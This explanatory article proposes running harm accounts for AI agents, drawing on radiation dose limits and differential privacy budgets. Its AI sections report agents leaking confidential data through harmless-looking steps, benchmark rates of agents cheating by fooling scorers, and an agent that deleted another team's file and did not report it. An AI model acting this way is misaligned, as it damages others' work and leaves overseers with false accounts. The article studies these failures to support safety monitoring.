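# Dose limits and privacy budgets as models for counting cumulative AI harm

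## How can AI actions that each look safe add up to serious harm?

Cumulative AI harm builds up over many actions of an AI system, none of which looks bad enough on its own to stop. The actions might be a chatbot's answers or the steps of an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as email, files and payment systems to carry out a task. One proposal is to keep a running total, as radiation protection specialists do with a worker's doses and statisticians do with losses of privacy when they publish data about people.

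Many existing safety checks keep no running total across actions. A filter reads one answer and passes or blocks it. An approval prompt asks the user to approve one sensitive step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes many controls on AI assistants in roughly these terms, and warns that steps which look fine one at a time can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI had learned this from experience. It had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods because the model did things that the existing evaluations had not caught. Part of the fix was a monitor that reads the whole run of actions as it unfolds. This helps within one long run, but doesn't by itself give anyone a record of the previous thousand runs or of what happened to other users.

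A harm account is a running total of the estimated harm from an AI system's actions. It can cover a session, a user, a system or a whole population. Each action adds a charge to the account. The budget is the total the account may reach before something must change, such as the agent stopping or a person taking over. The window is the period over which charges add up before some or all of them drop out.

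*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives an example that illustrates all four terms. A company runs fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The account belongs to the company, the window is one trading day, and the budget is $250,000, the most the company is willing to have at risk in that time. The charge for an order is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after the company cancelled or recovered what it could, which in this example is 52% of the order's value. An order of $15,000, about the median, adds $7,800 to the account, so 32 such orders nearly fill the day's budget. If a supplier's price jumps and all fifty agents place such an order at once, a check on single orders approves all fifty because each is within its cap, while a check against the account would block the last eighteen. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler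 simulated such a fleet, with orders of varying size, the checks on single orders let the company's exposure reach 2.4 times its limit on average.

### Four kinds of build-up

Money at risk is easy to track because the charges are visible and it makes sense to add them up. Other harms build up differently, so it matters which kind an account is meant to detect.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opens a confidential certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each step looks harmless alone, but together they leak confidential information. A running total that scores each step in isolation would miss the leak, because all three scores are about zero and so is their sum. To count the harm, something has to connect the email to the certificate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) starts with an even more ordinary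 request, to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent begins by searching the customer database, which is reasonable but brings private records into a task that will end with the agent sending something to other people.

In gradual build-up, many contacts slowly change one person, for example towards dependence or false belief. Think of a student who gets a chatbot to draft every essay. No particular essay does the damage, and there is no Tuesday on which the student stops being able to write. Harms like this tend to go missing from the usual records. Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, left out overreliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on people's relationships,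 because they rarely show up as separate incidents. (Hoffmann lists them as possible harms. Their absence from an incident database is no evidence about how common they are, in either direction.)

In population spread, effects too small to matter to one person build up across millions of people. Critics have accused the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India of favouring their own products in search rankings. If the critics are right, a shopper who sees the platform's own kettle above a competitor's loses almost nothing, but the competitor may lose a large part of its business. Hoffmann points out that even minor manipulation can do significant harm when a platform has so many customers. A reviewer would find little to object to in any one search, or in an account kept for any one shopper. Only an account that covers all searches, or the firms that lose business, might show the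 effect.

Harm can also add up through repeated chance, in which each action carries a small probability of the same bad event. For example, a coding agent might delete the wrong file once in a million actions. Large numbers of users matter here too, but unlike in population spread, the harm falls on the few people who lose their files and leaves nearly everyone else unaffected.

### The arithmetic of repeated chance

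Repeated chance is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose each action has probability *p* of causing the event, and the actions are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that a single action goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* actions in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one bad event is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

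Suppose each action has a probability *p* of one in a million of causing a particular harmful event, and a user's agent takes 50 actions a day. Over a year, that makes 18,250 actions and about a 1.8% chance that the user suffers the event. Most people would probably accept that risk of losing a file but not of losing a pension. With the same *p*, a developer with a million such users can expect about 18,250 events a year.

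The chance of at least one event is different from the expected number of events, which is *n* times *p*. For the single user the two are nearly equal (1.81% and 0.01825 events), but they diverge once *n* times *p* gets large, because only the expected number can exceed 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

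Test sets are typically too small to find such rates directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. A model that fails one time in a thousand has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand-query test without a failure, and one that fails one time in a million is almost certain to do so.

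Angell and colleagues measured how many harmful answers a single try can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get round safety training, to five small models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always picking the most likely next word. The researchers then had it pick words partly at random, as chatbots normally do, and drew 10,000 answers to each request. This time, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe on one try can differ over many.

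The same experiment is also a warning about the formula. About a quarter of the requests had still produced nothing harmful from Llama after 10,000 answers, while a few had done so on the first try. There isn't one *p* for the model. There is a different *p* for each request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could shift it by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues accordingly use a more general version,

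1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where each query has a probability of its own. Much of the total risk then often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues estimated those probabilities on a small set of queries and projected how the highest would grow as the number of queries rose. In tests of misuse, where they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is good going for rare events, though a charge that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a shaky thing to enter in an account.

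Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, provides useful data on agents. One test measures how often an agent cheats in an episode, which is a complete run on a task and includes many actions. Cheating includes taking shortcuts that fool the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

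OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8% of runs. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 55%. The table shows the same calculation for some other models. The single-run rates are Gray Swan's, and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash is taken from Faisal's report of it.

| Model | Cheating rate per run | Chance of at least one case in 10 runs | Chance of at least one case in 100 runs |
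|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These percentages don't apply to an office where agents do routine work. Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary, but it wrote them to test whether an agent would cheat. Real work may tempt agents to cheat much less often, or more often, and nobody can tell which from the test. Cheating also isn't always harmful, since a shortcut can fool a scorer without hurting anyone.

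The other weak point is the assumption that runs are independent. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. If all of Astra's cheating happened in just one of them, at a rate of 20%, the average would still be 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would be practically certain to see cheating within 100 runs, while a company whose work resembled any of the others would never see it. The 55% estimate would be right only for someone whose runs were a random mix of all 25 scenarios.

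A running total of harm will also tend to be too low if it relies on a monitor that misses cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, labelling both single actions and whole runs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

### Borrowing from radiation protection and differential privacy

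Radiation protection adds up a person's exposures and limits the total. The total is measured as effective dose, in sieverts, which weights each exposure by the type of radiation and the organ exposed. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the limit for workers as 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. According to the Health Physics Society, the International Commission on Radiological Protection derived the yearly figure from a total of about 1 sievert over a working life, which it judged tolerable.

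Differential privacy lets an organisation publish statistics about a group while limiting what those statistics reveal about any one member. Each query has a privacy loss, bounded by a number called epsilon (ε), and the losses are added together and counted against a budget. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the technique relatively mature, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it.

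Applying the rules of dose limits and privacy budgets to AI harm is a proposal, and researchers have built only parts of the system it would need. Yu and colleagues built a ledger that records whether any of a fixed list of harmful events has happened so far in an episode, and they use it to set the point at which a gate stops the agent. It checks outgoing messages against earlier reads of private data, so it can record the certificate leak. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget covers a whole fleet of agents, but they have tested it only in simulation, and they regard the problem of deciding how much of the budget each action should use as unsolved. If several losses share a cause but are counted as unrelated, the recorded total can stay within budget while the real loss exceeds it.

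*CASEL* (2026) has an optional ledger that is closer to a dose record. The ledger records an expected harm for each action the agent carries out directly, and blocks direct execution of any action that would take the total over a budget. The paper proves that the true total expected harm then stays within the budget, provided that each recorded amount is at least as large as the action's true expected harm. Best estimates don't meet this condition because some will be too low, so the paper describes the result as "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee". *Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses insurance as its model. Each action has a price, which is deducted from a reserve, and when the reserve can't cover the next action, the system takes a safer one or escalates the decision.

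All four designs are for agents that act through software. They are built around events that a log records at a definite moment, such as a payment or a leak. The cases of the student with the essays and the shopper with the kettle leave no such record.

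## How does radiation protection add up doses and set limits?

Radiation protection deals with harm that, like the student's lost ability to write, leaves no record when it happens. A nuclear worker who receives 10 millisieverts feels nothing. If the worker develops cancer twenty years later, doctors usually can't tell whether radiation contributed. So the field counts exposure, which instruments can measure at the time, and uses studies of large groups to estimate how much harm a given exposure does on average.

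### From absorbed energy to effective dose

The basic measure is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (1 Gy is one joule per kilogram). Absorbed dose alone predicts cancer risk poorly. Alpha particles, which plutonium emits, deposit their energy over very short tracks and do more damage per gray than gamma rays do. Organs also differ in how readily they develop cancer and how often that cancer kills.

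Two sets of weights correct for this. They come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most countries use as the basis for their rules. The current set is in ICRP (2007). The radiation weighting factor, w_R, is 1 for gamma rays and X-rays and 20 for alpha particles. Multiplying an organ's absorbed dose by w_R gives its equivalent dose, in sieverts (Sv). The tissue weighting factor, w_T, is the organ's share of the total harm when radiation reaches the whole body evenly. It is 0.12 for the lungs, 0.04 for the thyroid and 0.01 for the skin, and the factors for all the organs add up to 1. Effective dose, E, is then

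E = Σ w_T Σ w_R D,

where D is the absorbed dose to one organ from one type of radiation. The inner sum runs over the types of radiation and the outer sum over the organs.

Suppose a worker's lungs absorb 2 milligrays (mGy) from gamma rays and 0.5 mGy from alpha particles, while the thyroid absorbs 10 mGy from gamma rays.

| Organ | Equivalent dose | Tissue weighting factor | Contribution to effective dose |
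|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | (2 × 1) + (0.5 × 20) = 12 mSv | 0.12 | 1.44 mSv |
| Thyroid | 10 × 1 = 10 mSv | 0.04 | 0.40 mSv |
| Total | | | 1.84 mSv |

The thyroid absorbed four times as much energy per kilogram as the lungs but accounts for only about a fifth of the total effective dose. An effective dose of 1.84 mSv carries about the same estimated risk as 1.84 mGy of gamma rays to the whole body.

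The weights are rounded averages over both sexes and all ages, so effective dose works better for planning than for estimating one person's risk. ICRP (2021) recommends effective dose mainly for reducing the exposure of workers and the public. The ICRP has also changed the weights, so the total for a long career may include doses calculated with different weights.

Exposure to an outside source ends when the worker walks away, but material that someone has inhaled or swallowed keeps irradiating the body, for weeks in the case of iodine-131 and for decades in the case of plutonium. To calculate the committed dose, specialists estimate the total that the intake will deliver over the next 50 years (or up to age 70, for a child) and record all of it in the year of the intake. If a speck of plutonium is going to deliver 0.2 mSv a year for 50 years, the worker's record shows 10 mSv this year and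 nothing from that speck afterwards. Nobody has to revisit old intakes, and the worker's next employer doesn't have to count the remaining dose. The drawback is that the recorded dose is a forecast, based on a model of how long a typical body retains the material. For a 60-year-old, it includes radiation that he or she may not live to receive.

### Limits for cancer and limits for burns

Effective dose measures the risk of random effects, mainly cancer. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but doesn't make it more severe. If there is no safe dose, no limit above zero can rule out these effects, so limits on effective dose are meant to keep them acceptably rare.

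Skin burns and other tissue effects appear only when radiation damages enough cells, so each has a threshold, and a limit set below the threshold can prevent the effect altogether. These effects need their own limits because effective dose can be low even when they occur. Suppose weakly penetrating radiation gives 10 Gy to ten square centimetres of a worker's hand, enough to burn it. That dose is averaged over all the worker's skin and multiplied by 0.01, so it adds less than 0.1 mSv to the worker's effective dose. Rules therefore limit the dose to workers' skin to 500 mSv a year, averaged over a small patch.

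It isn't always clear whether an injury is a random effect or one with a threshold. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some research suggests that cataracts may be a random effect. The ICRP puts the threshold for the lens of the eye at about 0.5 Gy, and a US advisory council has recommended cutting the lens limit from 150 mSv a year to 50. The NRC regards the findings as preliminary and points out that 150 mSv is less than half the threshold. But a worker who received 150 mSv every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year.

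The ICRP's limit for workers is an effective dose of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with a maximum of 50 mSv in any single year. A worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year can therefore receive only 50 mSv more over the next four years. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, about ten chest X-rays by the figures in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. These limits count only regulated sources, so they exclude natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide.

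The US has the same public limit but lets workers receive up to 50 mSv every year, as the ICRP once recommended. When the ICRP lowered its recommendation around 1990, the NRC decided to keep the old limit. The NRC later concluded that matching the lower figure wasn't justified, because workers were already receiving less than that and changing the rules would be costly.

Both limits rest on a judgement about acceptable risk. The ICRP puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, so a worker who reached the tolerable career total of 1 Sv would have about a 1 in 20 chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer. In the US, the NRC set its limit in 1991 so that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer from the job would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

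That comparison holds only if most workers stay far below the limit. At 5% per sievert, a year at 50 mSv adds a 1 in 400 chance of dying of cancer later, which is higher than the yearly risk of a fatal accident in nearly any ordinary job.

### Pressure to go below the limit

Dose limits are one of three principles in radiation protection. The other two, justification and optimisation, are supposed to keep doses well below the limits. Justification means that any decision to expose people must do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping the chance of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (hence its American name, ALARA). The ICRP's full wording, in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, adds that economic and social factors should be taken into account. It also calls for restrictions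 on individual doses, because the cheapest way to reduce a group's total dose might leave a few people with most of it. Limitation sets a maximum dose that nobody may exceed, even when the first two principles would allow it.

Applying "reasonably" in practice requires a price on avoided dose. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) gives one example from the NRC, $5,200 per person-rem. (A rem is 10 mSv, so a person-rem could be 10 mSv to one person or 1 mSv to each of ten people.) A $20,000 shield that spared ten workers 1 mSv each would cost almost four times that price, so the operator could reasonably leave it out. If it spared them 10 mSv each, the avoided dose would be worth $52,000 and the operator should buy it. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, the NRC's price amounts to about $10 million for each death avoided.

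Reducing a worker's radiation dose can create other hazards. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who puts on full protective clothing and a respirator to enter an area with radioactive material in the air. The gear slows the worker down and can cause heat stress, which might do more harm than the small dose the gear prevents.

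Patients have no dose limit for their own medical care. A fixed limit would block life-saving treatments such as radiotherapy, which may deliver 60 Gy to a tumour, more than ten times the whole-body dose that would probably kill. The patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit, whereas a person living near a power station takes on some risk mostly for the sake of others. Justification and optimisation still apply, so the doctor needs a good reason for the procedure and should use no more radiation than it requires. The NRC (2026) has proposed extending some of this freedom to people who care for patients during treatment with radioactive materials, by letting them volunteer for higher doses.

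### Why doses add up

Adding doses over a career gives a useful measure of risk only if each millisievert carries the same risk, whatever came before it. The linear no-threshold model assumes exactly that. The added risk of cancer is a constant times the dose,

R = kD,

all the way down to zero. Ten doses of 10 mSv then carry a risk of 10 × 10k, the same as one dose of 100 mSv.

Under most other curves, these risks would not be equal. If risk rose with the square of the dose, the single dose of 100 mSv would carry ten times the combined risk of the ten small doses. If the body completely repaired the damage from each 10 mSv dose before the next, the ten small doses would carry no risk. In either case, a total of 100 mSv would be of little use without the size and date of each dose, which records can omit under the linear model.

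The main evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a 2012 study of 86,611 survivors, Ozasa and colleagues found that the death rate from solid cancers (cancers other than blood cancers) rose by about 42% per gray for people exposed at age 30 and observed at 70. The ICRP, quoted by the NRC, says that risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

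A rough calculation shows why small doses require very large studies. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If each sievert adds 5 percentage points to that risk, a dose of 100 mSv raises it to 20.5%, and a dose of 10 mSv raises it to 20.05%. In a group of *n* people, the number of cancer deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4√*n*. For the extra deaths to equal two standard deviations, a study would need about 26,000 people exposed to 100 mSv, or 2.6 million exposed to 10 mSv, which is a hundred times as many people for a tenth of the dose. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the exposed people and everyone else could produce a similar increase in deaths or hide a real one.

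The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) tries to get around this by following a very large number of workers in France, the UK and the US who wore radiation monitors on the job. Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that, among about 310,000 of them, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For a worker with a career total of 20 mGy, this would mean a solid cancer death rate about 1% higher. When the researchers looked only at totals between 0 and 100 mGy, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled, but with a wider margin of error. They had no smoking records for most workers, so they repeated the analysis without lung cancer, which changed the result only modestly.

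INWORKS matters because it studied workers who received small doses over many years, which is the kind of exposure that dose records contain. The bomb survivors received nearly all of their dose at once. If slow exposure gave the body time to repair most of the damage, the workers' slope should have been much lower than the survivors', but it wasn't. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that early results from the Million Person Study, a similar American project, also support a linear relation for some cancers.

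NRC staff also made a biological argument for the model in 2012. They argued that a threshold would require cells to repair DNA perfectly at low doses, or a single track of radiation to be incapable of starting a cancer, and they considered both unlikely. The NRC also cites a 2020 review of studies of doses up to 100 mSv, which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv.

Critics reply that cells repair DNA and that a small dose may prompt them to strengthen their defences, so a straight line drawn from high doses could overstate the risk. At very low doses, the margin of error in the risk estimates includes zero. Some critics also argue that a little radiation is good for people, an idea called hormesis. Petitioners asked the NRC in 2015 to abandon the linear model, partly on those grounds. The agency refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no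 major scientific advisory body that supported using it in regulation.

The evidence that risk rises in a straight line with dose is fairly good for the tens of millisieverts that a radiation worker may build up over a career. It is mostly an assumption at the public limit of 1 mSv a year, which is one-hundredth of the level at which the data from atomic bomb survivors become hard to interpret. The NRC acknowledged this when it adopted the model in 1991, describing the choice as a matter of policy. If the assumption is wrong, doses can still be added up, but the total will overstate the risk, or understate it if the true slope is steeper at low doses.

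### Small doses to large populations

Collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone in a group, measured in person-sieverts. Planners use it to compare ways of doing a job. If one way of repairing a pump would give ten workers 2 mSv each, and another would give three workers 5 mSv each, the collective doses are 20 and 15 person-millisieverts. A planner would probably choose the smaller crew unless 5 mSv brought someone too close to a dose limit.

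The same sum is much more doubtful when the doses are tiny and the group is very large. Suppose that 100 million people each receive 0.01 mSv, a tenth of a chest X-ray. Their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts, and multiplying by 5% gives 50 deaths. The ICRP accepts collective dose for comparing protective measures, but considers it inappropriate to forecast cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations.

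The warning is hard to reconcile with the linear model. If risk is proportional to dose all the way to zero, 50 is the correct expected number of deaths, even though nobody could identify them among the about 20 million people in that group who will die of cancer anyway. The ICRP's position makes more sense if the model is a cautious assumption for setting limits. Overestimating one person's minute risk does little harm when the aim is to keep doses down. Multiplying the same uncertain risk by 100 million produces a death toll that looks precise, although the plausible range runs from zero to well above 50. The total also hides how the dose is distributed. A thousand people with 1 Sv each would have the same collective dose, but each of them would face a serious risk.

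### The American dispute over ALARA

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, states that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". It directs the NRC to reconsider both and to consider fixed limits instead. The order is part of a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

The Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors and clean-up sites, has apparently moved away from ALARA, but when it did so, and how formally, is unclear. *DOE kills decades-old radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported in January that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended the department's use of the principle. Wright had initialled a memo on January 9 which, according to *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026), called the change highly urgent for companies in the department's pilot programmes. A week later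 a spokesperson denied the change, saying in an email quoted in Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified". By July, McDermott was reporting that the department had already stopped using ALARA, while Zhang wrote that it had rewritten its regulations in 2025 without public rulemaking.

The NRC published its own proposal on July 1, 2026. It would keep the main dose limits and the linear model but replace ALARA in the regulations with a series of measures that apply as doses rise towards a limit. It would also let some workers exceed the yearly limit if their average over several years stays low enough. The NRC rejected the fixed cancer threshold that the order had asked about because there is no scientific consensus that one exists. It also found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation.

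It complains that the word "reasonably" in ALARA no longer has any practical effect. Inspectors and operators came to expect plants to use every available way of reducing dose, however small the gain. Plants now vary widely in how much they pay to avoid a given dose, and most pay well above the NRC's own benchmark. The American Nuclear Society has made a similar complaint. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Camacho that ALARA was well intended but that people had misapplied it, at great cost to taxpayers, and had frightened the public about trivial doses.

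Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees that people misunderstand ALARA, but told McDermott that the NRC should keep and improve the principle because it already allows trade-offs. Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" means without scrapping the rule, but is open to persuasion. The expected savings are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the industry. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if doses rose slightly and workers demanded higher pay.

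The dispute depends largely on whether doses would rise towards the limits. The NRC expects them to stay far below, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, and the industry's trade association agrees. Both may be right about existing plants, which have equipment and habits from decades of ALARA. New companies with new designs are harder to predict. Higley pointed out that workers' average doses have been well below 50 mSv with ALARA in place, and suggested that the US may need to move towards the international limit if ALARA is dropped. This point is strong because the comparison with other industries depended on workers staying well below the cap. The NRC says that its limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. That is a fair description of a single year's dose, but a worker who received 50 mSv every year would reach 100 mSv in two years,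 and the bomb data show a clear risk at that level.

For people living near nuclear plants, the proposal would raise the annual dose that radioactive emissions should stay under from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv. The NRC estimates that 70 years at the new level would carry a 0.09% risk of fatal cancer, up from 0.04% at the current level, Nuclear News reports. These figures come from the linear model. At 0.25 mSv a year, the dose over 70 years is 17.5 mSv, which at 5% per sievert gives a risk of about 0.09%. The NRC expects real doses to be much lower, because the estimate assumes someone living at the edge of the site.

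The public comment period closed on August 31, 2026. A few days earlier, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still to come. In October the NRC completed a different rule, on using test data from demonstration reactors, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) calls the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule by early December, so ALARA seems to remain in force for the plants, hospitals and laboratories it regulates.

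## How does a privacy budget add up losses across queries?

Statisticians needed a running total because statistics that look harmless individually can reveal private information about a person when combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and regularly receives a count of how many are having cancer treatment. The count includes no names, but if it rises from 12 to 13 on the day a new employee starts, the employer has probably learned that the new employee has cancer.

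Other attacks of this kind are more complex than subtraction. *Data Protection's Composition Problem* (Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) includes a puzzle in which a census taker asks a man for the ages of his three daughters. The man replies that the ages multiply to 36 and add up to 13, then excuses himself to take his oldest to a piano lesson. Eight sets of ages multiply to 36. Two of those add up to 13 (1, 6 and 6, or 2, 2 and 9), and only the second has a single oldest child.

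In 2018, researchers used only the published tables from the 2010 US census to reconstruct the exact sex, age, race, ethnicity and census block of 46% of the population. By matching the reconstructed records against commercial databases, they correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Census Bureau's previous test had put the share who could be identified at 0.0038%. The sheer number of tables made this possible, even though nobody had undone the protections on any particular one.

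Older methods gave no way to predict this. One of them, *k*-anonymity, requires each record in a release to match at least *k* − 1 others on identifying details such as age and postcode. Two releases can each hide everyone in a group of 100 and still single someone out when combined. Fluitt and colleagues compare this to fitting furniture into a room. Knowing that a bed, a desk and a dresser have a total area of 54 square feet isn't enough to tell whether they will fit into a bedroom of 70 square feet, whereas the price of the set is simply the sum of the prices. Differential privacy measures privacy loss in a way that adds up more like a price.

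### Limiting what one person's record can change

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are identical except for one person's record. Let M be a method of answering a question about the data, with some randomness built in. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets *x* and *x*′ and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(*x*) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(*x*′) ∈ S].

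Changing one person's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. At ε = 0, the answers would be perfectly private but useless, because they wouldn't depend on the data at all.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, uses coin flips to meet the definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Any individual "yes" could be the result of a coin flip, but the researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of people say "yes", about 30% have cheated.

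The privacy loss of one particular answer *y* is the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(P[M(*x*) = *y*] / P[M(*x*′) = *y*]).

The loss is ln 3 when a cheat says "yes". It is −ln 3 when the coins make a cheat say "no", because that answer is evidence for the wrong conclusion. Epsilon is the maximum possible loss, and the actual loss is often lower or even negative.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of 1/ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, while the noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 14. The employer might see 21 cancer patients one day and 6 the next, and would learn almost nothing about the new employee from the difference.

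### Adding the epsilons

When two answers have independent noise, the probability of getting both is the product of their probabilities. The ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add. So queries with privacy parameters ε₁, ε₂, …, ε*ₖ* are together (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*)-differentially private, a rule called basic composition.

Suppose a respondent answers the tax question twice, with fresh coins, and says "yes" both times. The ratio is now 3 × 3 = 9. After one "yes", someone who began with no idea either way would be 75% sure that the respondent cheated. After two, they would be 90% sure. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to separate machine learning models. Suppose an attacker knows that either both of two models trained on a certain person's data or neither did. If independent attacks on the models would each make the attacker 75% confident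 that the data was used, together they make the attacker 90% confident, and managing each model's privacy separately can't prevent this.

If an organisation answers the same question again with fresh noise, it has to count the repeat against its privacy budget, since an analyst could otherwise ask a thousand times and average the noise away. The explainer *What is a privacy budget?* notes that the organisation can avoid this by storing the first noisy answer and giving it again, which uses no more of the budget.

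The budget can't be very large. Küchler and colleagues say the guarantee stops meaning much against the strongest possible attacker at an ε of around 7, when an attacker who started at even odds could be 99.9% sure. Under basic composition, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 each add up to a total ε of 10, which is well past that point.

Steinke shows that no rule is better than basic composition if the bound has to hold for every possible answer. If one person's record raises all 100 counts by 1, some sets of answers have a ratio of e^10. But they occur only when the noise on all 100 counts is positive, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so basic composition uses most of the budget to guard against something that almost never happens.

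### Where the square root comes from

A weaker definition leaves out such freak events. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(*x*) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(*x*′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly speaking, δ is the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The definition doesn't limit how large the loss can be when that happens. A system that published the entire database with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy it. So δ has to be tiny, and Steinke suggests a millionth or less.

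In return, the total grows much more slowly. Under the advanced composition theorem, which dates from 2010, *k* queries that are each ε-differentially private have a total of

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

A later method, zero-concentrated differential privacy, bounds the whole distribution of the loss instead of just its maximum. Its total is a little lower:

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε²/2.

The table compares the three rules for queries at ε = 0.1, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the last two.

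| Number of queries | Basic composition | Advanced composition | Zero-concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 | 5.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 |

For ten queries, plain addition gives the lowest bound on total privacy loss. The other two rules include an allowance for losses that run above average, and with so few queries that allowance alone is larger than the worst-case total from plain addition. Advanced composition gives a lower bound than plain addition starting at 29 queries. All three bounds are valid, so an organisation can use whichever is lowest.

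The square root appears because the average loss is far below the maximum. In randomised response with the coins weighted so that ε is 0.1, each respondent gives the true answer 52.5% of the time and the false one 47.5%. The loss is +0.1 or −0.1, and its average is 0.005. Steinke proves that the average is never more than ε²/2, which here is exactly 0.005. The average can't equal ε because probabilities have to add up to 1, so if some answers are more likely with one dataset than with its neighbour, others must be less likely.

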